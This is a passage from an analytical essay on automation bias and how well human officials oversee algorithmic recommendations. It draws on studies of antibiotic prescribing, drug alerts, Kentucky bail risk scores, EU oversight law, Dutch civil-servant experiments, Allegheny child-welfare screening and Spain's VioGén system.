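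The same problem could arise in an office that rewarded officials for making their own assessments. The caseworker could enter "refer for enforcement" as her own view without opening the folder, and her record would show an independent decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this in the maze experiment by paying more for right answers, however people reached them. An office can do that only if it eventually finds out which answers were right.

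### Less reliance without less over-reliance

Reliance fell mainly on images where following the AI was a good idea. With the fixed bonus, the share of suggestions people accepted fell by 44 percentage points on images where the AI was better and by 7 points on images where people were better. With the targeted bonus, the reductions were 21 and 9 points. The AI's answers appear to have been wrong every time on the images where people were better, so only the 7- and 9-point reductions represent less over-reliance.

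Holstein and colleagues describe the larger reductions as under-reliance, meaning that people failed to follow good advice. Yet accuracy on those images went up. With the fixed bonus, people accepted only 30 per cent of the AI's answers on these images but were right 84 per cent of the time. So they must have pressed "solve" and then given the right answer on roughly half of them, although the people who had originally labelled the images mostly disagreed about them. Most likely, participants copied the AI's answer, so they were still relying on it even though the experiment recorded them as independent.

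Over-reliance also did not cause most of the errors on the images where people did better than the AI. With no bonus, people got half of these images wrong but accepted the AI's answer on only 22 per cent. The other errors came after they pressed "solve". Some people may have copied the AI there too, and others may have misidentified a distorted image in a hurry. Even a bonus that made everyone think would not have prevented all of these mistakes.

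### Saving effort or saving time

The five-minute limit allowed ten seconds per image, while the researchers expected people to need about 20 seconds to solve one. They chose the limit so that time spent on one image would leave less for the others. This makes the experiment more like casework, but a participant could then have a good reason to accept the AI's answer, to save time, even if she found thinking effortless.

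Suppose accepting an answer takes five seconds and solving an image takes 20. A participant with no bonus who wants to finish all 30 images can solve ten and accept the AI's answers for the other 20, which takes exactly 300 seconds. Solving one more would take an extra 15 seconds, in which she could have accepted three other answers. Since the AI is right half the time, those three would earn her 9p on average, more than the 6p she could get for any single image. She should therefore accept two thirds of the AI's answers, however much she enjoys solving the images.

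People with the fixed bonus got through the most images, an average of 26.9, compared with 25.4 with no bonus and 23.6 with the targeted bonus. If they had really solved most of them at 20 seconds each, they would have run out of time much earlier. They may have been quicker than the researchers expected, but copying would also explain their pace. They reported no more mental load than people with no bonus, even though they pressed "solve" far more often. People with the targeted bonus reported a higher load, which suggests that at least some of them were thinking harder.

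An experimenter could separate effort from time by showing every image for the same 20 seconds, even if participants answered sooner. Accepting the AI's answer would then save them mental effort but no time. If they still accepted wrong answers that they could have corrected in those 20 seconds, lack of time could not be the reason.

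## Trials and rules that require a written reason

Holstein and colleagues paid a bonus for thinking in their experiment. Public offices can rarely do this, and often require officials to give reasons instead. The immigration caseworker has to type a reason whenever she rejects the program's category. This requirement might make her read the file more carefully, or it might make her accept the program's category to avoid writing an explanation.

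### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that antibiotics can't cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes the plan for a large American trial of ways to reduce this. The planners suspected that many doctors already knew the guidelines, so more teaching would achieve little. Meeker and colleagues (2016) reported the results in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. The trial lasted 18 months and included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, some or all of three measures.

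The first measure, *accountable justification*, resembles the caseworker's text box. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that didn't call for one, the screen showed a summary of the guideline and a prompt for a reason, which other clinicians could then read in the patient's record. A doctor who cancelled the order didn't have to give a reason. The second measure listed alternative treatments on the screen. The third was an email comparing the doctor's prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

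| Measure | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate after 18 months | Extra change compared with no measure (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 per cent | 13.1 per cent | – |
| Written justification | 23.2 per cent | 5.2 per cent | −7.0 points (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1 per cent | 6.1 per cent | −5.0 points (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9 per cent | 3.7 per cent | −5.2 points (−6.9 to −1.6) |

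Prescribing fell a good deal even without any of the measures, perhaps because the doctors knew that researchers were watching and had all taken a short course on the guidelines. An earlier pilot, which Persell and colleagues (2016) reported in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows how large this effect can be. The prescribing rate for the same kind of diagnosis fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent in a year, but the researchers could not link the fall to any of the three measures. The pilot was probably too small to establish whether the measures worked. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, gives the pilot's result as an odds ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

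The larger trial is good evidence that people more often choose an option when only the alternative requires a reason. This effect was desirable in the trial because the guideline was usually right for these diagnoses. In an immigration office, the same pressure would also make officials accept wrong categories. The trial provides little evidence on whether people check more, because the doctors had already seen their patients when the prompt appeared.

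It is less clear that the typing put doctors off. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, another review, describes how the prompt worked in the pilot. Doctors could avoid typing by leaving the box empty, but the record would then read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given", which would still be embarrassing. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature* (CDS is clinical decision support, software that advises doctors) treats the prompt as adding both effort and social pressure. The emails about peers added no work to any prescription, yet they reduced prescribing by nearly as much as the prompt did. Refusing an antibiotic also takes effort, since the doctor may have to explain why to a disappointed patient. Concern about what colleagues would think therefore seems a better explanation than dislike of typing,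 though the trial did not test one against the other.

### Drug warnings that take a click to dismiss

Software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations usually makes overriding a warning easier than following it. The doctor has already picked a drug when the warning appears. She can dismiss it with a click, whereas following it means finding another treatment. If people tend to do what takes less work, doctors would be expected to dismiss most of these warnings. In the hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings, or 92 per cent.

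The clinicians may have had good grounds for overriding the warnings, because many warnings don't matter for the patient concerned. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides in primary care and judged 158 of them, just under a third, inappropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The rest were apparently reasonable, so the override rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully clinicians decide, as it is for caseworkers.

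Many of these systems ask for a reason but let the doctor choose one from a menu. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found the same few phrases repeatedly, such as "will monitor as recommended" and "patients have already tolerated this combination". In the study of 496 overrides, doctors wrote an explanation in their own words only 3.6 per cent of the time. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38 per cent of them, and for another 43 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which explains little. Of the 13,461 entries they typed themselves, 68 per cent were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

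If the caseworker could also type nonsense such as "Gjgfh", filling in the text box would take her almost no effort. The box would no longer discourage her from overriding recommendations or looking for errors, but it would not make her think or leave a useful record.

*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital that made overriding much harder by requiring doctors to contact a pharmacist, listen to the reasons for the warning, and obtain a password that changed every day. They still overrode 65.3 per cent of the warnings, compared with between 49 and 96 per cent in earlier studies. The study had no comparison group and counted only fairly serious warnings, so it can't show how many overrides the password prevented. But it does suggest that people will go to some trouble to override a computer once they have made up their minds.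 Similarly, self-rated experts in the study by Wolczynski and colleagues mostly kept the financial choices they had already made. The caseworker usually hasn't made up her mind when she sees the category, so a smaller obstacle may be enough to stop her from overriding it.

### Having to answer for a decision

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to others. Tetlock's experiments in the 1980s found that accountability can reduce some biases and lead people to think in more complex ways, according to Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested its effect on people using an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not.

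These participants had to answer for everything they did, including following the aid, and disagreeing with it took no extra work. The experiment therefore supports holding people accountable for their decisions in general, but not requiring a written reason only when they override the aid.

Results were less encouraging in a simulator study of professional pilots, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling some pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who *felt* accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were better at cross-checking the automation. But naturally careful pilots may also be the ones who feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable improved their checking.

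Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), explains why the results vary. People are most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares more about how people reached it than about the outcome, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People tend to move towards the audience's view if they know it, and to look for arguments to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

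The caseworker's text box meets few of these conditions. She sees the office's view of the case before she starts, and she can avoid explaining her decision by agreeing with it. If she overrides the category, she writes the reason after deciding, when she is more likely to defend the decision than to question it. A manager could come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by telling her in advance that she will have to discuss some of her files with an experienced colleague, including files where she accepted the category.

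The right kind of accountability can correct mistakes that come from too little thought, but it won't supply knowledge that someone lacks. Lerner and Tetlock also describe experiments in which people who were held accountable gave more weight to irrelevant details because they were trying to consider everything.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Kentucky, judges decide within about a day of an arrest whether the defendant must pay to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A court employee, the pretrial officer, usually presents the case by telephone, and the judge decides in a few minutes.

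The officer also works out a risk score from twelve yes-or-no questions. Under the version in use from March 2011, for example, another pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one. Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge heard the level but not the score. In June 2011 a new law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

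*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* notes that judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. A few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to Albright (2025) in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge followed the recommended default, release without money bail, for only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges followed it for more than 70 per cent of these defendants, and others almost never did. If all judges had always followed it, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead, it rose by four, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the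 law.

A recommendation and a request for a reason don't always produce deference. This is consistent with the effort explanation, since saying "flight risk" takes little effort. But the recommendation did change some decisions, and Albright tried to find out why. If recommendations changed decisions only by informing judges about risk, this one should have had no effect, because judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011.

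It had a substantial effect. In Albright's data, judges released 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail before the law. Afterwards, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, for whom nothing had been recommended. This is compatible with the four-point rise in releases, because Stevenson and Doleac also counted defendants who paid to get out, and many of those whom judges now released without payment might otherwise have paid.

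Part of the 15 points could have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also obliged judges to consider them. Albright therefore compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it. Those just below were 12.7 points more likely to be released without money bail after the law, and 6.5 points more likely before it. The earlier difference reflected the change of label and the higher rate of previous felony convictions among defendants just above the line. Both were still present after the law, so the remaining 6.2 points are an estimate of the recommendation's own effect. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, Albright put the effect at between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges released only 16 per cent of defendants just above the line without money bail, so this is an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. The range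 leaves out much of the uncertainty, because it treats several estimates as exact and there were less than three months of data from before the law.

A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Judges could hardly have learned anything new from the words "low risk" when a person arrested for a minor offence had none of the risk factors. Yet the share of these people released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

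### Blame or effort in Kentucky

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a judge loses 10 points of reputation if someone released without money bail causes trouble, and 2 points for each person kept in jail. In Albright's model, judges lose nothing if a defendant who paid causes trouble, because asking for money looks like the right decision. If half of the defendants asked for money can't pay, the judge loses an average of 1 point by setting money bail. The judge therefore releases without money bail anyone whose risk of causing trouble is 10 per cent or less. If the legislature takes half the blame, the judge loses 5 points instead of 10 when someone released this way causes trouble, and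 so releases anyone whose risk is up to 20 per cent.

The work of giving a reason could have the same effect. The requirement to give one applied to the same defendants as the recommendation and began at the same time, so Albright's comparisons can't separate them. But in this example, giving a reason would have to burden the judge by a full point to raise the limit from 10 to 20 per cent, which is as much as setting money bail does on average. That seems implausible for two words on the telephone, unless the judge hardly minds jailing people. Judges also didn't have to do extra work to check the recommendation, because they heard about the case in the same kind of call before and after the law.

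Blame also explains why judges so often rejected the recommendation. Kentucky elects its judges, and Stevenson and Doleac point out that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but may never notice a harmless person in jail. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk scores. The state made other changes too, so this evidence is only suggestive. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American courts, who used scores strategically to cope with competing pressures.

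Slides for an earlier version of Albright's study show that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Effort can't easily explain this result either, because giving a reason takes the same effort in both cases. Judges may have expected more criticism if a Black defendant reoffended, or they may have been prejudiced.

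Protection from blame therefore fits the Kentucky results better than effort does, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Some judges may have thought they ought to follow the legislature's wishes. A better test would be whether the recommendation had more effect on judges about to face an election. The Kentucky results are also weak evidence about offices where overriding takes real work, because the judges decided after a short call and gave their reasons aloud.

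### What the law asks of human reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises. The Article doesn't cover a decision that a person really makes with the help of a score. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. If the person routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

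In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice broadened the scope of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score in its own decisions. Under either test, Article 22 may still apply to an office where a caseworker accepts sixty categories without opening a folder. But Article 22 doesn't specify how much work it should take her to disagree, or which of her decisions need a reason.

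Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with over-reliance more directly. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in welfare, policing and migration. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

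These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in a law that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as welfare and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The caseworker's screen could probably satisfy the wording of Article 14. She can override any category, and an hour of training would make her aware of automation bias. A court might decide that oversight isn't effective when the screen discourages overrides, but no provision states this expressly. Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons for acceptances. It lets people harmed by certain decisions ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether the official accepted or overrode the recommendation.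 However, the office has to explain only if the person asks, after the official has already decided.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that treat a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, described meaningful review in the 2023 edition of its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh up the recommendation alongside other factors and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

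That gives an office some reason to record acceptances, since an explained override already shows that someone thought about the case. But the guidance doesn't forbid requiring a reason only for overrides. None of these rules expressly addresses the arrangement that led the caseworker to stop checking in the earlier calculation.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules have a more basic problem. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that, according to research, people can't do reliably. People tend to defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and when they override them, they often make the decision worse. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because the human overseer makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and then takes the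 blame for its mistakes.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that doing so is appropriate for the decision and that its proposed form of human oversight works, with evidence from tests. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

The experiments described so far support only part of Green's argument. The maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which easier checking reduced over-reliance, suggest that poor oversight often comes from the conditions of the work rather than a fixed inability. Green's objection is much stronger where officials can't find out whether a category is right, since a text box won't help them judge it. His demand for tests is sensible in either case. An agency could plant known errors in the files and count how many its officials catch with and without the text box.

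There is still a good case for requiring reasons, and one argument is that it deters arbitrary overrides. Stevenson and Doleac found that in Virginia, which used a risk score to identify offenders who could avoid prison or jail, the strictest judges diverted about 20 per cent of low-risk offenders and the most lenient nearly 70 per cent. If judges had to write down why a low-risk offender should go to prison, some might find that they had no good reason. An official who overrides a category because she dislikes someone's nationality would at least have to invent another reason.

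The other argument for requiring written reasons is that they leave a record. A person who appeals can see what to dispute, and a supervisor can notice when one official justifies every override with the same phrase. The people who maintain the program can also learn what information it lacks. If thirty officials write that it didn't account for a pending appeal, they can add appeals to the data.

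The value of the record depends on what people write. An entry such as "flight risk" or "physician approved override" would not help much with an appeal. If an office collects reasons only for overrides, it will learn about the errors that officials caught but not about the wrong categories they accepted.

An office could ask for reasons in a random tenth of files, chosen after the official has decided and regardless of which button she pressed. In the earlier example, where a reason took 10 units of effort, this would add an average of 1 unit per file, and accepting would no longer save her any writing. She would sometimes have to explain why she had accepted a category without opening the folder, which would give her an incentive to open it first, provided the office did not let her paste in "I agree with the assessment".

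## Experiments with officials and counts of their overrides

Most experiments on automated advice have used students or people recruited online, who may not behave as officials do. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands that gave nearly the same task to members of the public and to civil servants. The first two, in early 2020, had 605 and 904 members of the public. The third, in February 2021, had 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies.

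### Choosing which teacher to dismiss

Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a secondary school. This role was realistic for the public too, because Dutch school boards can include parents and other volunteers. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the school could keep only two. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. They told both groups that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

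The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the evaluations were positive, mixed and negative. The teacher who scored 4 never had the negative evaluation, so nobody could follow both the scores and the evaluations. The idea came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

| Participants | Source of the scores | Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dismissed the teacher with the worst evaluation | Dismissed the third teacher |
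|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, first study | Algorithm | 11.5 per cent | 77.3 per cent | 11.2 per cent |
| Public, first study | Consultants | 11.9 per cent | 81.0 per cent | 7.1 per cent |
| Public, second study | Algorithm | 10.8 per cent | 81.6 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| Public, second study | Consultants | 9.5 per cent | 83.3 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 4.8 per cent | 89.1 per cent | 6.0 per cent |
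| Civil servants | Consultants | 8.6 per cent | 83.9 per cent | 7.5 per cent |

Few people in any group followed the scores. In the first study, the teacher with the algorithm's lowest score lost her job about as often as the third teacher, who came last on neither the score nor the evaluation. In the first two studies together, members of the public followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants (11.1 per cent and 10.5 per cent), and with this many people a true difference of more than about four points is unlikely. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants, by a difference too large to attribute to chance.

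Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias, but they tested for something narrower than using an automated cue in place of one's own search. They asked whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. This is a good test of whether people place special faith in machines, but it shows little about effort, because accepting a consultant's score saves as much work as accepting a computer's. A caseworker who never opened a case file would show no automation bias on this test if she accepted her colleagues' recommendations just as carelessly.

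The experiments also measured reliance rather than over-reliance. The teachers were invented, so there is no fact about which of them would have performed worst. Someone who believed the scores were 95 per cent accurate might have had good reason to follow them.

### A task with nothing to look up

Checking the score took almost no effort, since the written evaluation was in the same table, and nobody had to give a reason for overriding the score. In the caseworker model, the effort of checking (c) is then close to zero and the effort of justifying an override (j) is zero, so checking is worthwhile even for someone who hardly minds making a mistake. The effort explanation therefore predicts that most people will read the evaluations and few will follow the score blindly, as happened here. Skitka found much the same when she put the computer's reading and the gauges' reading on one sheet of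 paper.

The result fits less well with the idea that people simply trust whatever a computer tells them. But it does not test the effort explanation, because no group had to work harder than another to see the evidence. To test it, the researchers could have put the evaluations at the end of a ten-page personnel file for half the participants, and asked some of them to justify going against the score.

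In the first two studies, the researchers also excluded people who finished the questionnaire in under three minutes or failed an attention check. Survey researchers often do this, and for most purposes it improves the data. But the effort explanation is partly about people who rush, so these exclusions may have removed some of the people it is meant to explain.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest another reason why their results differ from those in aviation. Pilots are used to reliable automation and trust it, whereas many of the survey participants had little experience of algorithms or had heard mainly about their failures. Deference might therefore grow as officials get used to an accurate tool. This seems plausible, and a short survey could not have detected it. Such growth would not show that mental effort is the cause, however, because officials who use an accurate tool for a year also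 learn that checking it rarely finds an error.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third studies also tested for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For half the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the other half, she had a typical Dutch surname. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent. The table shows how often they dismissed her.

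| Participants | Source of the scores | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Algorithm | 10.6 per cent | 11.6 per cent |
| Public | Consultants | 6.2 per cent | 12.9 per cent |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| Civil servants | Consultants | 10.7 per cent | 7.1 per cent |

When the results for algorithmic and human advice are combined, members of the public dismissed El Amrani 12.3 per cent of the time and the teacher with the Dutch name 8.6 per cent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as evidence that people follow both kinds of advice selectively. For the algorithm alone, however, the difference was only one percentage point. They found no reliable evidence that the effect depended on the source of the advice, but the study was too small to rule it out. Even the combined difference is uncertain, because it is statistically significant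 only on a test for an effect in the expected direction, and it was no longer significant when they left out people who had not read the task properly.

Another weakness of the design is that El Amrani always had the lowest score. The experiment therefore can't show whether people were more willing to believe a low score about her or were discriminating against her and more willing to dismiss her whatever her score.

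The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing El Amrani less often. A few weeks earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had selected benefit claims for closer scrutiny with an algorithm that used nationality as a factor. Staff checked these claims by hand but still wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly families with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. A third of the civil servants in the survey mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

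Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. One result supports the second claim. Among the 498 civil servants who did not know that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. But civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned research programme. Without a similar survey from before the scandal, one can't tell how much each explains the results.

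Effort can't explain why the surname made a difference in the survey, because dismissing one teacher took no more work than dismissing another. In an office, though, effort and prejudice could reinforce each other. A caseworker who expects the program to be right about people from a certain country will see less point in opening their folders, and so will miss more of the program's errors about them.

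### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Case records show what officials do in real cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call staff decide whether to *screen in* a report, or send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of items of administrative data about a family into a score from 1 to 20.

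When the tool scored a child's risk of being removed from home at 18 or more, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. They needed no approval to investigate a case with a low score.

For more than a year, a software fault made some of the data appear as zero, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low, though most were close to correct. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. After excluding reports that the law required staff to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, they had 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, from before and after the tool arrived.

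Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that carried the mandatory label and overrode the label in the other 34 per cent. When the label was wrong, meaning that the recalculated score would not have triggered it, they overrode it in 43 per cent of cases. They also seemed to compensate for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others.

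The investigations suggest that staff were responding to real problems. Among the families they visited in that range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15 per cent of the others.

These results count against a simple effort explanation, in which people accept a recommendation whenever overriding it takes more steps. Getting a supervisor's approval probably takes more effort than typing a short reason, yet staff got approval for a third of the labels. Because they needed approval whether the label was right or wrong, the effort of getting it can't explain why they overrode wrong labels more often.

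Staff also took the tool into account. For cases that should have been labelled mandatory according to the recalculated score, the chance of investigation rose from 58 per cent before staff had the tool to 71 per cent afterwards.

The results fit a more careful version of the effort explanation. Staff had to listen to the caller whatever the score was, and they already had access to the county's records, so they had done much of the checking before they decided, unlike the caseworker with her unopened folder. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and wonder whether people who start work with a score on the screen would do as well.

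Accepting the label made work for the agency, which then had to send a social worker to visit the family. The agency investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it had no capacity for more. Staff who knew this had a reason to turn some cases away. The need for a supervisor's approval may even have made overriding easier in one respect, since the supervisor would share the blame if the child later came to harm. The study did not measure any of these influences.

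It also does not show that staff recognised the errors. A call worker who ignored the score and went entirely by what the caller told her would investigate fewer of the families with a wrong mandatory label than of those with a correct one, without suspecting a fault, because the wrongly labelled families were at lower risk on average. De-Arteaga and colleagues also recalculated the scores from records that had sometimes changed since the call, for example because staff had identified a different person as the abuser. If an investigation led to the change, the recalculated score would agree with the decision to investigate partly because of that decision. The researchers think such changes had little effect compared with the fault.

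### Police officers and VioGén

Spanish police assess domestic violence with a screen closer to the caseworker's. VioGén, which the interior ministry introduced in 2007, rates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women by January 2025.

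*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, describes how the program worked at the time. An officer answered 39 yes-or-no questions about matters such as the reported attack, the man's jealousy and the victim's circumstances. The program used the answers to assign one of five levels of risk, from "not appreciated" to "extreme", and each level required certain protective measures. The officer was then shown a summary of the answers and asked whether he or she agreed with the level. An officer who disagreed had to choose another level and give reasons.

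Officers agreed with the program about 95 per cent of the time, according to the same book. The effort explanation predicts a high rate of agreement when only disagreement requires a reason. But the figure is old and, though often repeated, appears to come from a single count. González Álvarez and colleagues took it from a 2014 work by Zurita. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites the same work, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also cites a 2014 study. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, had no access to the system's data and could not make a new count.

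The ministry has changed the questionnaire several times since 2014. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that it announced a major overhaul in January 2025 after questions about how well the system worked. The new version, VioGén-2, came into effect on 30 June 2025, and *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026), the official monthly statistics, lists only four levels, the lowest being "low". The old count may not apply to VioGén-2.

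Eticas infers from the 95 per cent that officers treat the level as more than a recommendation and leave the decision to the system. That may be true of some officers, but there are other possible explanations. The program works from the officer's own answers, so if he has interviewed the woman and ticked every sign of danger he noticed, he has little reason to be surprised by the result. An officer who wants a higher level could also go back and change a doubtful "no" to "yes", which would count as agreement and save him from giving a reason.

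González Álvarez and colleagues describe officers choosing whatever level they think appropriate, while AlgorithmWatch mentions only raising the score. If officers in practice only raise the score, the 5 per cent figure leaves out every case in which they thought the level was too high but let it stand.

Eticas cites another researcher's suggestion that officers question the system less when they have more work. Either lack of time or mental effort could explain this. The effect of asking officers for reasons when they change the level would be easier to test. If the ministry stopped asking in a random half of assessments and officers then changed the level more often in that half, the work of giving reasons would be the likely cause.

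### What an override rate can show

The override rate limits how many errors officials can have corrected. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and r is the share that officials override, they can have corrected at most r/e of the errors. If r is at least as large as e, they could have corrected all of them.

Suppose that officials override ten of 1,000 recommendations, or 1 per cent. If 100 of the recommendations are wrong, officials accept at least 90 errors, even if every override is justified. If only ten are wrong, the same ten overrides could correct them all.

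An override rate of 5 per cent, as in the Spanish count, would mean 50 overrides in 1,000 assessments.

| Wrong levels in 1,000 assessments | Most that 50 overrides could correct | Fewest wrong levels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 50 | 150 |

These are the best cases, since some of the overrides may have replaced a correct level with a wrong one. If there were 100 wrong levels and only 30 of the 50 overrides were right, officers corrected 30 per cent of the errors and added 20 new ones.

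Nobody can simply count VioGén's wrong risk levels, because a high level brings police protection, which is meant to prevent the predicted violence. If a woman at high risk comes to no further harm, the level may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the killing of a woman rated at low risk. One such death can show how serious a failure may be, but not how often officers accept levels they should have changed. Even a correctly estimated low risk will sometimes end in violence. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system, told The New York Times, where the article first appeared, that there would be more killings without it. That may be true even if officers miss errors they could have caught.

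A high override rate can also mislead. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overrode 34 per cent of the mandatory labels overall and 43 per cent of the wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 labels were wrong, for example, staff would have overridden 86 wrong labels and 254 correct ones.

| | Wrong labels | Right labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode the label | 86 | 254 | 340 |
| Staff accepted the label | 114 | 546 | 660 |

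Staff would have accepted more than half of the wrong labels, and three quarters of their overrides would have been of correct labels. Overriding the same number of labels at random would have caught 68 of the wrong ones, only 18 fewer than staff. The 254 overrides of correct labels were not necessarily mistakes, because "correct" means only that the software had calculated the label properly. The county expected staff to consider things the score left out, such as what the caller had told them.

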